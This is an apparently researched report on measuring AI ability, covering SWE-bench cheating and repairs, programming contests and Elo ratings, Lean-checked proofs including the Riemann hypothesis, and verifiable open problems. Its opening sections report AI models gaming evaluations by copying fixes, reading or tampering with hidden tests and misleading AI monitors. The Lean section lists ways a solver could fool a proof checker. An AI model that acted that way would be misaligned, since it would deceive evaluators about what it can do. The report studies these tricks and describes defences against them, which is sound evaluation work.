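METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the 270-hour figure extrapolates far beyond the longest one.

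Counting cheating runs as failures can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found copied fixes in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Counting those runs as failures would have reduced the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor sealed the project histories, restricted internet access and reran the benchmark, the model scored 73.0%. It could evidently pass most of the tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some fixes from training.

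### Repairs and their costs

Yu and colleagues strengthened test suites in two stages. They had a language model write tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run, then had it write plausible but wrong patches and add tests to reject them. An initial set of generated tests exposed wrong patches on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding the first stage's tests raised this to 198, and adding the second stage's raised it to 251. The process cost $4.98 per strengthened task, or about $1,250 in total, not counting the time spent inspecting the tasks by hand. It requires a correct reference solution, so evaluators can't use it on a problem that nobody has solved.

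Property-based testing can work without a reference solution. The evaluator states rules that any correct output must satisfy, and a program checks them on many random inputs. For sorting, the output must be in order and must contain each value as many times as the input does. The faulty program breaks the second rule whenever a list contains a repeat, so the test can catch the error only if some of the random lists contain repeats. If each list has ten numbers between 1 and a million, only about one list in 22,000 contains a repeat, and a test of 1,000 lists would miss the error about 96% of the time. If the numbers are between 1 and 10, nearly every list contains one. Two rules are enough to define correct sorting, but writing a complete set for a large software project would be far harder.

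Evaluators can block some shortcuts by limiting what a model can access. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on the original tasks and prevented tampering, but models could still write code tailored to the tests. Evaluators can also delete project history from after the task's starting point, block internet access and run the scorer where the model can't alter it.

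A repair can block one route to protected material and leave another open. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route a model had used, and replaying it confirmed that it no longer worked. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and a model read it in one of seven new runs. The researchers therefore recommend running models again after every repair and reviewing the new passes. New runs also show whether the task is still solvable. Three models had passed a robotics task by retrieving a published description of the robot. After the researchers blocked internet access, only one of nine new attempts succeeded.

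Reviewing transcripts can catch shortcuts that isolation misses, though AI reviewers are unreliable on complex code. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a monitor missed a violation of the task's instructions because the model's explanation described it as a way to keep older code working.

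Luo and colleagues used a second AI judge to challenge the first one's verdict. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31, and the AI judges matched them on all 31, but runs that people agree on are probably easier to judge.

Human review is slow and expensive. OpenAI audited only 138 of Verified's 500 tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and 286 of Pro's 731, with at least five reviewing each. This required at least 828 reviews for Verified and 1,430 for Pro.

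## Programming contests and ratings

A programming contest's judge is also a test suite, and it can miss errors in the same way. But contests add conditions that ordinary benchmarks lack. The setters keep the problems and test inputs secret, so a model that competes on the day can't have been trained on them. Entrants have a fixed number of hours. People attempt the same problems at the same time, and their scores provide a *human reference*, the performance a result must beat to count as superhuman.

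The judge also limits how long each program may run, which separates efficient methods from slow ones. Suppose the task is to find the two closest numbers in a list. A program that compares every pair makes about 500,000 comparisons on a list of 1,000 numbers and about 500 billion on a list of a million. At a billion comparisons per second, the short list takes half a millisecond and the long one more than eight minutes. A program that sorts the list and compares only neighbours can handle a million numbers in under a second.

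### How the contests keep score

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, the problem setters divide each problem into subtasks with different limits on the input. A program that compares every pair of items in a list might earn the points for short lists but none for long ones. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, gives no partial credit. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes both formats. Two websites, Codeforces and Japan's AtCoder, run frequent open contests, and AtCoder also holds an annual final in two divisions.

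| Contest | Entrants | Length | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC World Finals | Teams of three sharing one computer | 5 hours; 12 problems in 2025 | Number of problems solved, then least penalty time |
| IOI | Individual school students | Two 5-hour days; three problems a day | Up to 100 points per problem, awarded by subtask |
| Codeforces standard round | Anyone, online | Usually 2 to 3 hours | Points for each problem, which fall with time and wrong submissions |
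| AtCoder algorithm final | Individual finalists | 7 hours; five problems in 2026 | Fixed points for each problem, then least penalty time |
| AtCoder heuristic final | Individual finalists | 10 hours in 2025, two days in 2026; one problem | Quality of the solution |

In the ICPC, a team that solves a problem after 100 minutes and two wrong submissions receives 140 minutes of penalty time, because each wrong submission adds 20 minutes. The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem and awards medals to about half the contestants, with gold for roughly the top twelfth.

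Some formats also guard against weak tests. Codeforces contestants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input on which it fails. In AtCoder's heuristic final, where nobody knows the best possible solution, entrants see a provisional ranking as they work. *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) explains that the final ranking uses different inputs, so doing well only on the provisional inputs doesn't improve a program's final rank.

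### What a rating measures

A contestant's place depends on who else entered. Ratings put results from different contests on a common scale. Most descend from the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. For a player with a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, which means ten wins in every 11 games. Players who do better than expected gain points, and those who do worse lose them.

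Codeforces applies the formula to a round by treating it as a match between every pair of entrants. Evaluators can use the same approach to rate a model that never competed. They have the model attempt the problems from a past round, work out where its score would have placed it, and find the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish there.

For example, suppose 110 people rated 2,000 entered a round and the model's score would have put it 11th, behind ten of them. A contestant rated 2,400 has a 1 in 11 chance of finishing behind each of the 110, and so on average would finish behind ten. The model's estimated rating for that round is therefore 2,400.

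An estimate of a model's Codeforces rating depends on the evaluator's choices. In a standard Codeforces round, a problem is worth fewer points with each passing minute, so the evaluator has to decide when a model that ran months later would have submitted its answer. The evaluator also has to decide how many of the model's attempts to count. The model's training data may also include solutions to past problems.

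The estimate becomes unstable near the top of the field. In the example, moving from 11th to 10th raises the rating by 20 points, while moving from third to second raises it by 122, from 2,693 to 2,815. First place gives no finite estimate, because even a contestant with an enormous rating would be expected to lose occasionally. A model that always wins might therefore be slightly or vastly better than the runner-up. Adding stronger opponents helps only while there are any left to add. On an undated Codeforces list, the top user is rated 3,792 and the tenth 3,376, so very few people are available to test a system at that level.

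A single number also can't show that one contestant is stronger on some kinds of problems and weaker on others. Ficek and colleagues gave models one attempt at each problem in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of olympiad-level contest problems. Their small contest model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, solved 71.6%, and the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 69.5%. But on the 2025 ICPC problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 65.8% and Nemotron-3-Nano-CC averaged 51.0%.

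A single win can also suggest a very different level of ability from a rating. In December 2025, ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that its results over several contests equated to only 66th place among active users, because it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests.

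### From AlphaCode to the AtCoder finals

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated huge numbers of programs for each problem, filtered them and submitted a few. It finished around the middle of the field in simulated Codeforces rounds. In 2024, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 competed in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and narrowly missed a bronze medal. OpenAI's o3 model later passed the gold threshold within the official submission limit. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system ranked ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

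An OpenAI model led for much of AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic final in 2025 but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* puts his winning margin at about 9.5%.

At the ICPC World Finals later that year, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, while the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, as AI News (2025) reports. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12, and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. The failed attempts could not have dropped OpenAI below first place, because penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved ten, enough for second place among the university teams. ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026) put the next World Finals in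 November 2026, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

OpenAI then won both AtCoder finals in July 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organizers had chosen a heuristic problem designed to favour people, but Psyho said that OpenAI had "completely demolished" the human finalists. He guessed that the finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

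OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm final and scored 8,300 points. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists the problems' values as 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. The runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300 points, which must have come from A, B and D because no human finalist solved C or E. The AI system solved C quickly but needed about three hours for D, so different problems were hard for the system and for the human finalists.

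The system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let it use more computing power on each problem. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the system could not have solved most of the five problems. Because OpenAI used a model close to one it was about to sell for general use, the win is better evidence of wider programming ability than a win by a purpose-built contest system would be.

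### The IOI 2026 trial

Ficek and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia developed such a purpose-built system and ran it during the IOI in August 2026. It scored 535.4 out of 600. Among nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen, a student at Nanjing Foreign Language School, had the highest score, which Global Times (2026) gives as 498.27. The gold medal threshold was 361.12.

The researchers collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from programming websites, and packaged them with tests and reference solutions. They had another company's model, GLM-5.2, write worked solutions, then trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra to imitate those solutions. They left out contest-specific reinforcement learning because it would have exceeded their computing budget for a model that large. On their much smaller Nano model, it had improved the single-attempt result at the 2025 IOI by only about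 two percentage points, compared with about 25 from imitation.

The trained model, Ultra-CC, scored 59.4% on the 2025 problems when it submitted one program per problem. The researchers then compressed it, which reduced that score to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast. They accepted worse individual attempts because their method, GenCorrect, depends on making a great many. For each problem, it worked in five rounds:

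1. The model wrote up to 200 programs.
2. A script discarded those that did not compile, sorted the rest into ten groups of similar programs and submitted one from each.
3. The judge returned a score for every subtask.
4. The model received these scores and several of the earlier programs, and aimed its next attempts at the subtasks that still lacked full marks.

In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, 100 test inputs, and a script for scoring the results. The system submitted the ten highest-ranked programs, which brought the total to the official limit of 50 submissions per problem.

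The feedback made a large difference. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of Ultra-CC averaged 304 points with one submission per problem, 344 with ten and 502 with 50. The gold threshold that year was 438.3. The ICPC's pass-or-fail verdicts helped less, as the same version rose from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving.

According to the researchers, the system worked during the official sessions, before the problems were public. It had no internet access but could run code locally, as the contestants could. It was not an official entrant, and nobody from the IOI supervised the run, so the evidence that it followed the rules is the researchers' own account.

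The margin over Xu was also less secure than a single score suggests. After the contest, the researchers ran the standard version of GenCorrect, without the larger final round, five times on the same problems. Its scores averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0, which would have lost to Xu, to 545.8.

### Were the conditions equal?

Xu and Ultra-CC had the same hours and the same number of submissions under the rules, but very different resources. Ultra-CC could write up to 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest. That many programs would take roughly 900 million tokens, including reasoning, if they were about as long as its answers to the 2025 problems. It used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors at once. A submission limit is also much less restrictive for a system that can choose the best ten of 1,000 programs than for a contestant who has written only one. Ficek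 and colleagues acknowledge that the two did not have equal resources.

Whether this makes the contest unfair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The system had to write programs that passed the judge's tests and pick them out within 50 submissions, so brute force alone did not produce the score. The result is good evidence that Nvidia's system can solve most IOI problems in the time allowed. It is much weaker evidence about the model on its own, which would have missed a gold medal at the 2025 IOI if limited to one program per problem. Large resources are not always necessary, since ALE-Agent's win cost about $1,300 in model fees.

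The ICPC trials differed from the human contest in other ways. Gemini worked remotely and started ten minutes after the human teams, under the organizers' guidance. An OpenAI researcher confirmed that OpenAI's system could run its code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). Neither system faced the rule that a team's three members share one computer.

The contests also differ in the strength of their human competitors. The IOI is for school students, so beating its best contestant does not show that a system is better than the best adult programmers. AtCoder's finals set a much higher standard, because the algorithm division had 12 of the world's strongest contestants. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder set the problems and ran the judging system.

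Even a win in a heuristic contest partly measures speed, since Psyho's estimate implies that people could have matched the score with more time. In algorithm contests, as in FrontierMath, the setters normally know a solution in advance. Heuristic contests leave more room to go beyond what people already know, because the setters don't know the best solution. Sakana AI says that ALE-Agent found a new algorithm that did better than the one the setters intended.

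### What contests leave out

A contest problem states exactly what the program must do, what inputs it will receive and how the judge will score it. Programmers at work often have to find out what a customer wants, and may discover halfway through that two requests conflict. Unstated requirements made some SWE-bench tasks unfair, but they are an ordinary part of a programmer's work.

Contest programs are also short. Psyho described AtCoder's algorithm finals as demanding a great deal of thought but relatively little code. The contestant starts with an empty file, so the result is weak evidence of whether a system can find its way around a million lines that other people wrote, or change one part without breaking another. Nobody needs to read the program, fix it or adapt it to a new database after the contest, and it can receive full marks even if no other programmer could understand it.

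Heuristic contests are somewhat closer to industrial work. In the one ALE-Agent won, contestants had to plan production for machines that build other machines, a task CNews compares to real problems in manufacturing and logistics. But the setters had already done part of an engineer's job by deciding which costs and constraints mattered and combining them into one score.

Contest results are harder to generalize when a model has been trained specifically for contests. Such training raised the Nano model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro from 17.6% to 71.6%, but Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold outside competitive programming.

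## Proofs checked by machine

A claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof, because an answer key can confirm only a number and a test suite can confirm only that a program works on some inputs. Someone then has to check every step of the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a *formal proof* as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof usually has too many steps for a person to check, so mathematicians check it with software such as Lean.

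### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose the claim is that "A and B" implies "B and A", whatever statements A and B stand for. In Lean, the theorem and its proof fit on two lines:

```
theorem swap_and (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The first line names and states the theorem. `Prop` means that A and B are propositions, ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The second line is the *proof term*, which serves as the proof.

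Programming languages sort values into *types*, such as whole numbers and lists. Lean treats each proposition as a type too, and any value of that type is a proof of the proposition. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". The function on the second line does this by swapping the two proofs in the pair.

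Checking the theorem takes four steps:

1. Lean translates both lines into a fully explicit form, filling in details that the author left out.
2. The kernel, the small program at Lean's core, works out the type of the proof term. Since b is a proof of B and a is a proof of A, the function returns a proof of "B and A".
3. The kernel compares this type with the statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem. If the second line had returned ⟨a, b⟩, they would not match, and Lean would reject it.
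4. The user asks Lean for a list of the axioms, or unproved assumptions, on which the theorem depends.

Proof terms for serious theorems are enormous, and people rarely write them out. Instead, they use *tactics*, small programs that build the term. Neither the tactic nor the person or AI system using it has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the resulting term. In *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Subramanian (2026) describes the design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms".

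The list of axioms matters because a user can add new ones, and a single false axiom is enough to prove any statement, as Lean's manual explains. A user can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which Lean records as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, and the theorem above needs no axioms.

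### A valid proof of what?

When someone announces that Lean has checked their proof, an evaluator still has three separate things to find out:

- whether the proof is valid;
- whether it proves the formal statement in question;
- whether that statement says what the mathematician meant.

The kernel is supposed to determine whether a proof is valid, but it is software and can have bugs. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Programmers have therefore written other versions of the kernel in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

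A valid proof can still prove a different statement from the one claimed. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describes a user who names a complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, although it is not the Riemann hypothesis. A user can also redefine whole numbers or addition so that an easy theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can catch these substitutions by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement.

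No program can check whether the trusted copy states the intended claim. A *misformalization* is a formal statement that differs from the claim the mathematician meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person translating it into Lean leaves out "above 2", a solver can disprove the statement at once, because 2 is even but not the sum of two primes. The kernel would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

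Two announcements by OpenAI in 2026 show that a Lean proof can fail to match what people say about it. In September, the company released a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean kernel checked only the code, so mathematicians who want to rely on the paper have to check it themselves.

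In October, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the Lean code released later proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the proof has no errors.

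### Guarding against a dishonest solver

A mathematician writing Lean by hand may make mistakes but rarely tries to fool the kernel. AI systems, however, sometimes exploit a verifier's weaknesses, as the cheating on coding benchmarks shows. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes how Epoch AI protects a benchmark of 492 unsolved conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database. One of them, proposed in 2025, is that when the squares 1², 2², 3² and so on up to *n*² are each divided by *n*, the remainders add up to at most (*n*² − 1)/2. For *n* = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. Anyone can test small values of *n*, but only a proof covers every value. An AI model found a proof for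 $86.

For each conjecture, the model receives a statement in Lean and must prove either the conjecture or its negation. It works in one container, a clean copy of Lean compiles its proof in a second, and a program called SafeVerify judges the result in a third. None of the containers has network access. The arrangement blocks several kinds of cheating:

| What a model might try | What stops it |
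|---|---|
| Tampering with Lean, its library or the statement file | Only the text of the proof leaves the model's container |
| Hiding code that runs while Lean compiles the proof | Compilation takes place away from the program that gives the verdict |
| Proving a different statement | SafeVerify compares the theorem with Epoch's own copy |
| Redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial | SafeVerify requires the definitions to be identical to Epoch's |
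| Adding an axiom, or leaving a gap with `sorry` | SafeVerify allows only the three standard axioms |
| Inserting a theorem that the kernel never checked | SafeVerify runs every part of the submission through a fresh kernel |

Epoch still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation of the containers. As a further test, Adamczewski rechecked the submissions of one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with Comparator, an independent tool that does the same job as SafeVerify. The number of conjectures resolved fell from 147 to 144. Comparator did not confirm the submissions for five conjectures because of an unusual defect in their Lean statements, but it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected after running out of computing resources. Epoch plans to use Comparator in future versions.

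### What the models proved

Tsoukalas and colleagues collected the 492 conjectures and translated them into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system they developed, resolved 44 of them (9%). Claude Opus 4.8 later resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, each with one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $50 per attempt. Their cost per success was similar to that of AlphaProof Nexus.

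AlphaProof Nexus maintains a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files in which `sorry` marks the unproved steps. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise the sketches and can call AlphaProof, a specialized theorem prover, to fill individual gaps. The kernel cannot measure how close an unfinished proof is to success, so other Gemini models rank the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system favours higher-ranked sketches and stops when one has no gaps left and passes validation. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of 353 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

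Adamczewski's agents were much simpler, with a command line, a text editor and a way to see how much time and money remained. Yet Opus 4.8 resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus. The difference may be due to the model rather than the design, because Opus 4.8 came out three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a more informative comparison within the benchmark, the same models did not score higher with a more elaborate agent design or with access to 476,000 mathematics papers.

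On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a spending limit of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43%. The share resolved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, raising the limit from $50 to $200 adds about six points, and Fable 5 would need about $2,000 per conjecture to reach 54%.

Failed attempts account for most of the cost. The conjectures that Opus 4.8 resolved cost about $10 on average. If it spent the full $50 on each of the other 345, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per resolved conjecture.

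These results are good evidence that models can find new proofs without a person guiding them, but weaker evidence that they can do what human experts can't. Tsoukalas and colleagues asked Gemini to leave out famous problems, and Adamczewski thinks most of the remaining conjectures had received little attention. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47% of them, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references. A specialist who spent a week on one of these conjectures might well have solved it too.

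Misformalization is another reason for caution. Conjectures about whole numbers are fairly easy to translate, but an AI agent translated these. People reviewed the 44 that AlphaProof Nexus resolved and found no errors. Nobody reviewed the rest for OEIS Open, and Adamczewski expects some of the translations to be wrong. Faulty statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture without "above 2", are often easier to resolve, so they are probably more common among the conjectures that models resolved than in the full set. This could inflate every model's score, though Adamczewski sees little reason for it to favour one model over another.

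### Fermat's Last Theorem

A Lean proof can also be a translation of mathematics that people already know. In September 2026, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

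Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled and checked the code himself. He said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But it shows that AI agents can write and connect an enormous number of formal proofs, work that had previously taken specialists years.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Two months later, a Lean proof of similar size settled a question that had been open since 1859. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, mathematicians could deduce a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed.

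On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, but no conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

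The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, said they had full confidence in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof met each of four criteria. The criteria came from the Xena post, published on 12 November, eight days before the proof, so nobody could have chosen them to suit it.

1. **The formal statement is correct.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of it 16 months earlier. In words, Mathlib's version says that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, whereas a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.
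2. **The library compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers wrote a file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Comparator and another tool, con-leche, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several independent checkers accepted the exported file, which is plain data and cannot run any malicious code hidden in the original. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

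Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda checked the full proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and con-leche checked it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. Nanoda therefore used at most about 37 hours of thread time, and con-leche at most about three and a half, to check a file of more than 61 billion bytes, which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

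Some checkers had trouble with a proof this large, but none rejected it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check it because they did not support one of its constructions. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five modules but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model that helped find the proof, so repeats by other people matter. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on a machine without network access reproduced the exported file byte for byte. Two of Sutherland's runs using Lean's official kernel were still unfinished on 22 November, but the kernel had already accepted every module separately on his machine. The communities' statement also lists it among the checkers that had accepted the exported file.

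Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right, but the formal statement and the tools that compared it with Alpöge's theorem must also be sound. A mistake in the statement is very unlikely, since it is short and experts had examined it in advance.

Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study, for example, how many primes end in 7. The same name can refer to broader conjectures that include other L-functions. His proof does not cover those functions, some of which come from elliptic curves.

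### Correct but not understood

Machine checking gave mathematicians confidence that a theorem was true without an understanding of why. They had usually gained both together. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO.

Review by mathematicians, the usual way to check a proof, is much slower. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared parts of a rival proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI reports that they were still working through his 900-page draft after volunteers had checked 17 million lines of Lean. But a mathematician who confirms Masullo's proof by reading it will also learn how it works.

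Experts can recover the ideas from a machine-checked proof, but this takes time. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods in Alpöge's proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

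Most AI-written Lean code has received far less scrutiny. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. When the Xena post appeared, nobody had systematically applied its four tests to them. A sign error had already led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code.

The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute considers awarding the prize.

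## Unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check

Some open problems in mathematics are searches for an object with certain properties, such as a number, a network or a table of symbols. Evaluators can write a program that tests for those properties without an answer key, even if nobody has ever found such an object. The solver doesn't have to write a formal proof, because producing the object settles the question.

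### Three Latin squares of order 10

A *Latin square* of order *n* is an *n* × *n* table filled with *n* different symbols so that no symbol appears twice in any row or column. Two Latin squares are *orthogonal* if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of symbols exactly once. The two squares of order 3 below are orthogonal because all nine pairs are different.

| First square | Second square | Pairs |
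|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 | 0 1 2 | 00 11 22 |
| 1 2 0 | 2 0 1 | 12 20 01 |
| 2 0 1 | 1 2 0 | 21 02 10 |

Mathematicians have found pairs of orthogonal squares of order 10, but nobody knows whether three squares of that order can all be orthogonal to one another. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, include this problem in HorizonMath, a benchmark of mostly unsolved problems. The solver submits three tables containing 300 numbers in all. A verifier has to check that:

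1. there are exactly three tables, each 10 × 10, with only the numbers 0 to 9 as entries;
2. each of the 30 rows contains ten different numbers;
3. each of the 30 columns contains ten different numbers;
4. each of the three possible pairs of tables, laid one over the other, gives 100 different pairs of numbers.

A verifier that did not count the tables would accept an empty list, which has no rows, columns or pairs to break the other rules.

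A computer can make these checks in a tiny fraction of a second, but there are about 10³⁷ Latin squares of order 10. Whether three of them can be mutually orthogonal is still an open problem. Rosin (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Mutually Orthogonal Latin Squares (MOLS) at 33 Orders*, explains that even with well-developed techniques, nobody can search all the possibilities. For 33 other orders, Rosin used GPT-6 Astra to find larger sets of orthogonal squares than anyone had published, and checked every set with his own code.

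### A check that works in one direction

The verifier could confirm that three such squares exist, but it could never confirm that they don't. This is *one-sided verification*. If the squares don't exist, every solver will fail, and the result will look the same as if they existed but the solvers were too weak to find them.

The history of Latin squares includes both an impossible task and a solvable one that long went unsolved. In 1782, Leonhard Euler conjectured that no pair of orthogonal Latin squares exists for orders 6, 10, 14 and so on. Gaston Tarry proved him right about order 6 in 1901 by working through the cases by hand, but in 1959 Ernest Parker found a pair of order 10. An evaluator who had asked for pairs of both orders in 1850 would have seen only failures, with no way of knowing that only the order 6 task was impossible.

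### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI released 14 problems of this kind in early 2026 as a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, and expanded the set to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts them into four tiers of notability. The examples below come from the pilot announcement.

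| Tier | Epoch's standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Posed at least ten years ago; at least two independent teams have worked on it | Construct networks that avoid certain patterns of triangles |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy with this as typical output | Construct surfaces of a certain type with any number of singular points |
| Major advance | The typical mathematician in a broad field, such as number theory, would take note | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetries of a group called M23 |
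| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any field would want to know | Find an algorithm that decides whether passing a knot through itself once can untie it |

Each problem has its own verifier. For the polynomial problem, a program computes the symmetries of the submitted polynomial. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, which no program can test completely. For these, the solver submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a brute-force search. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

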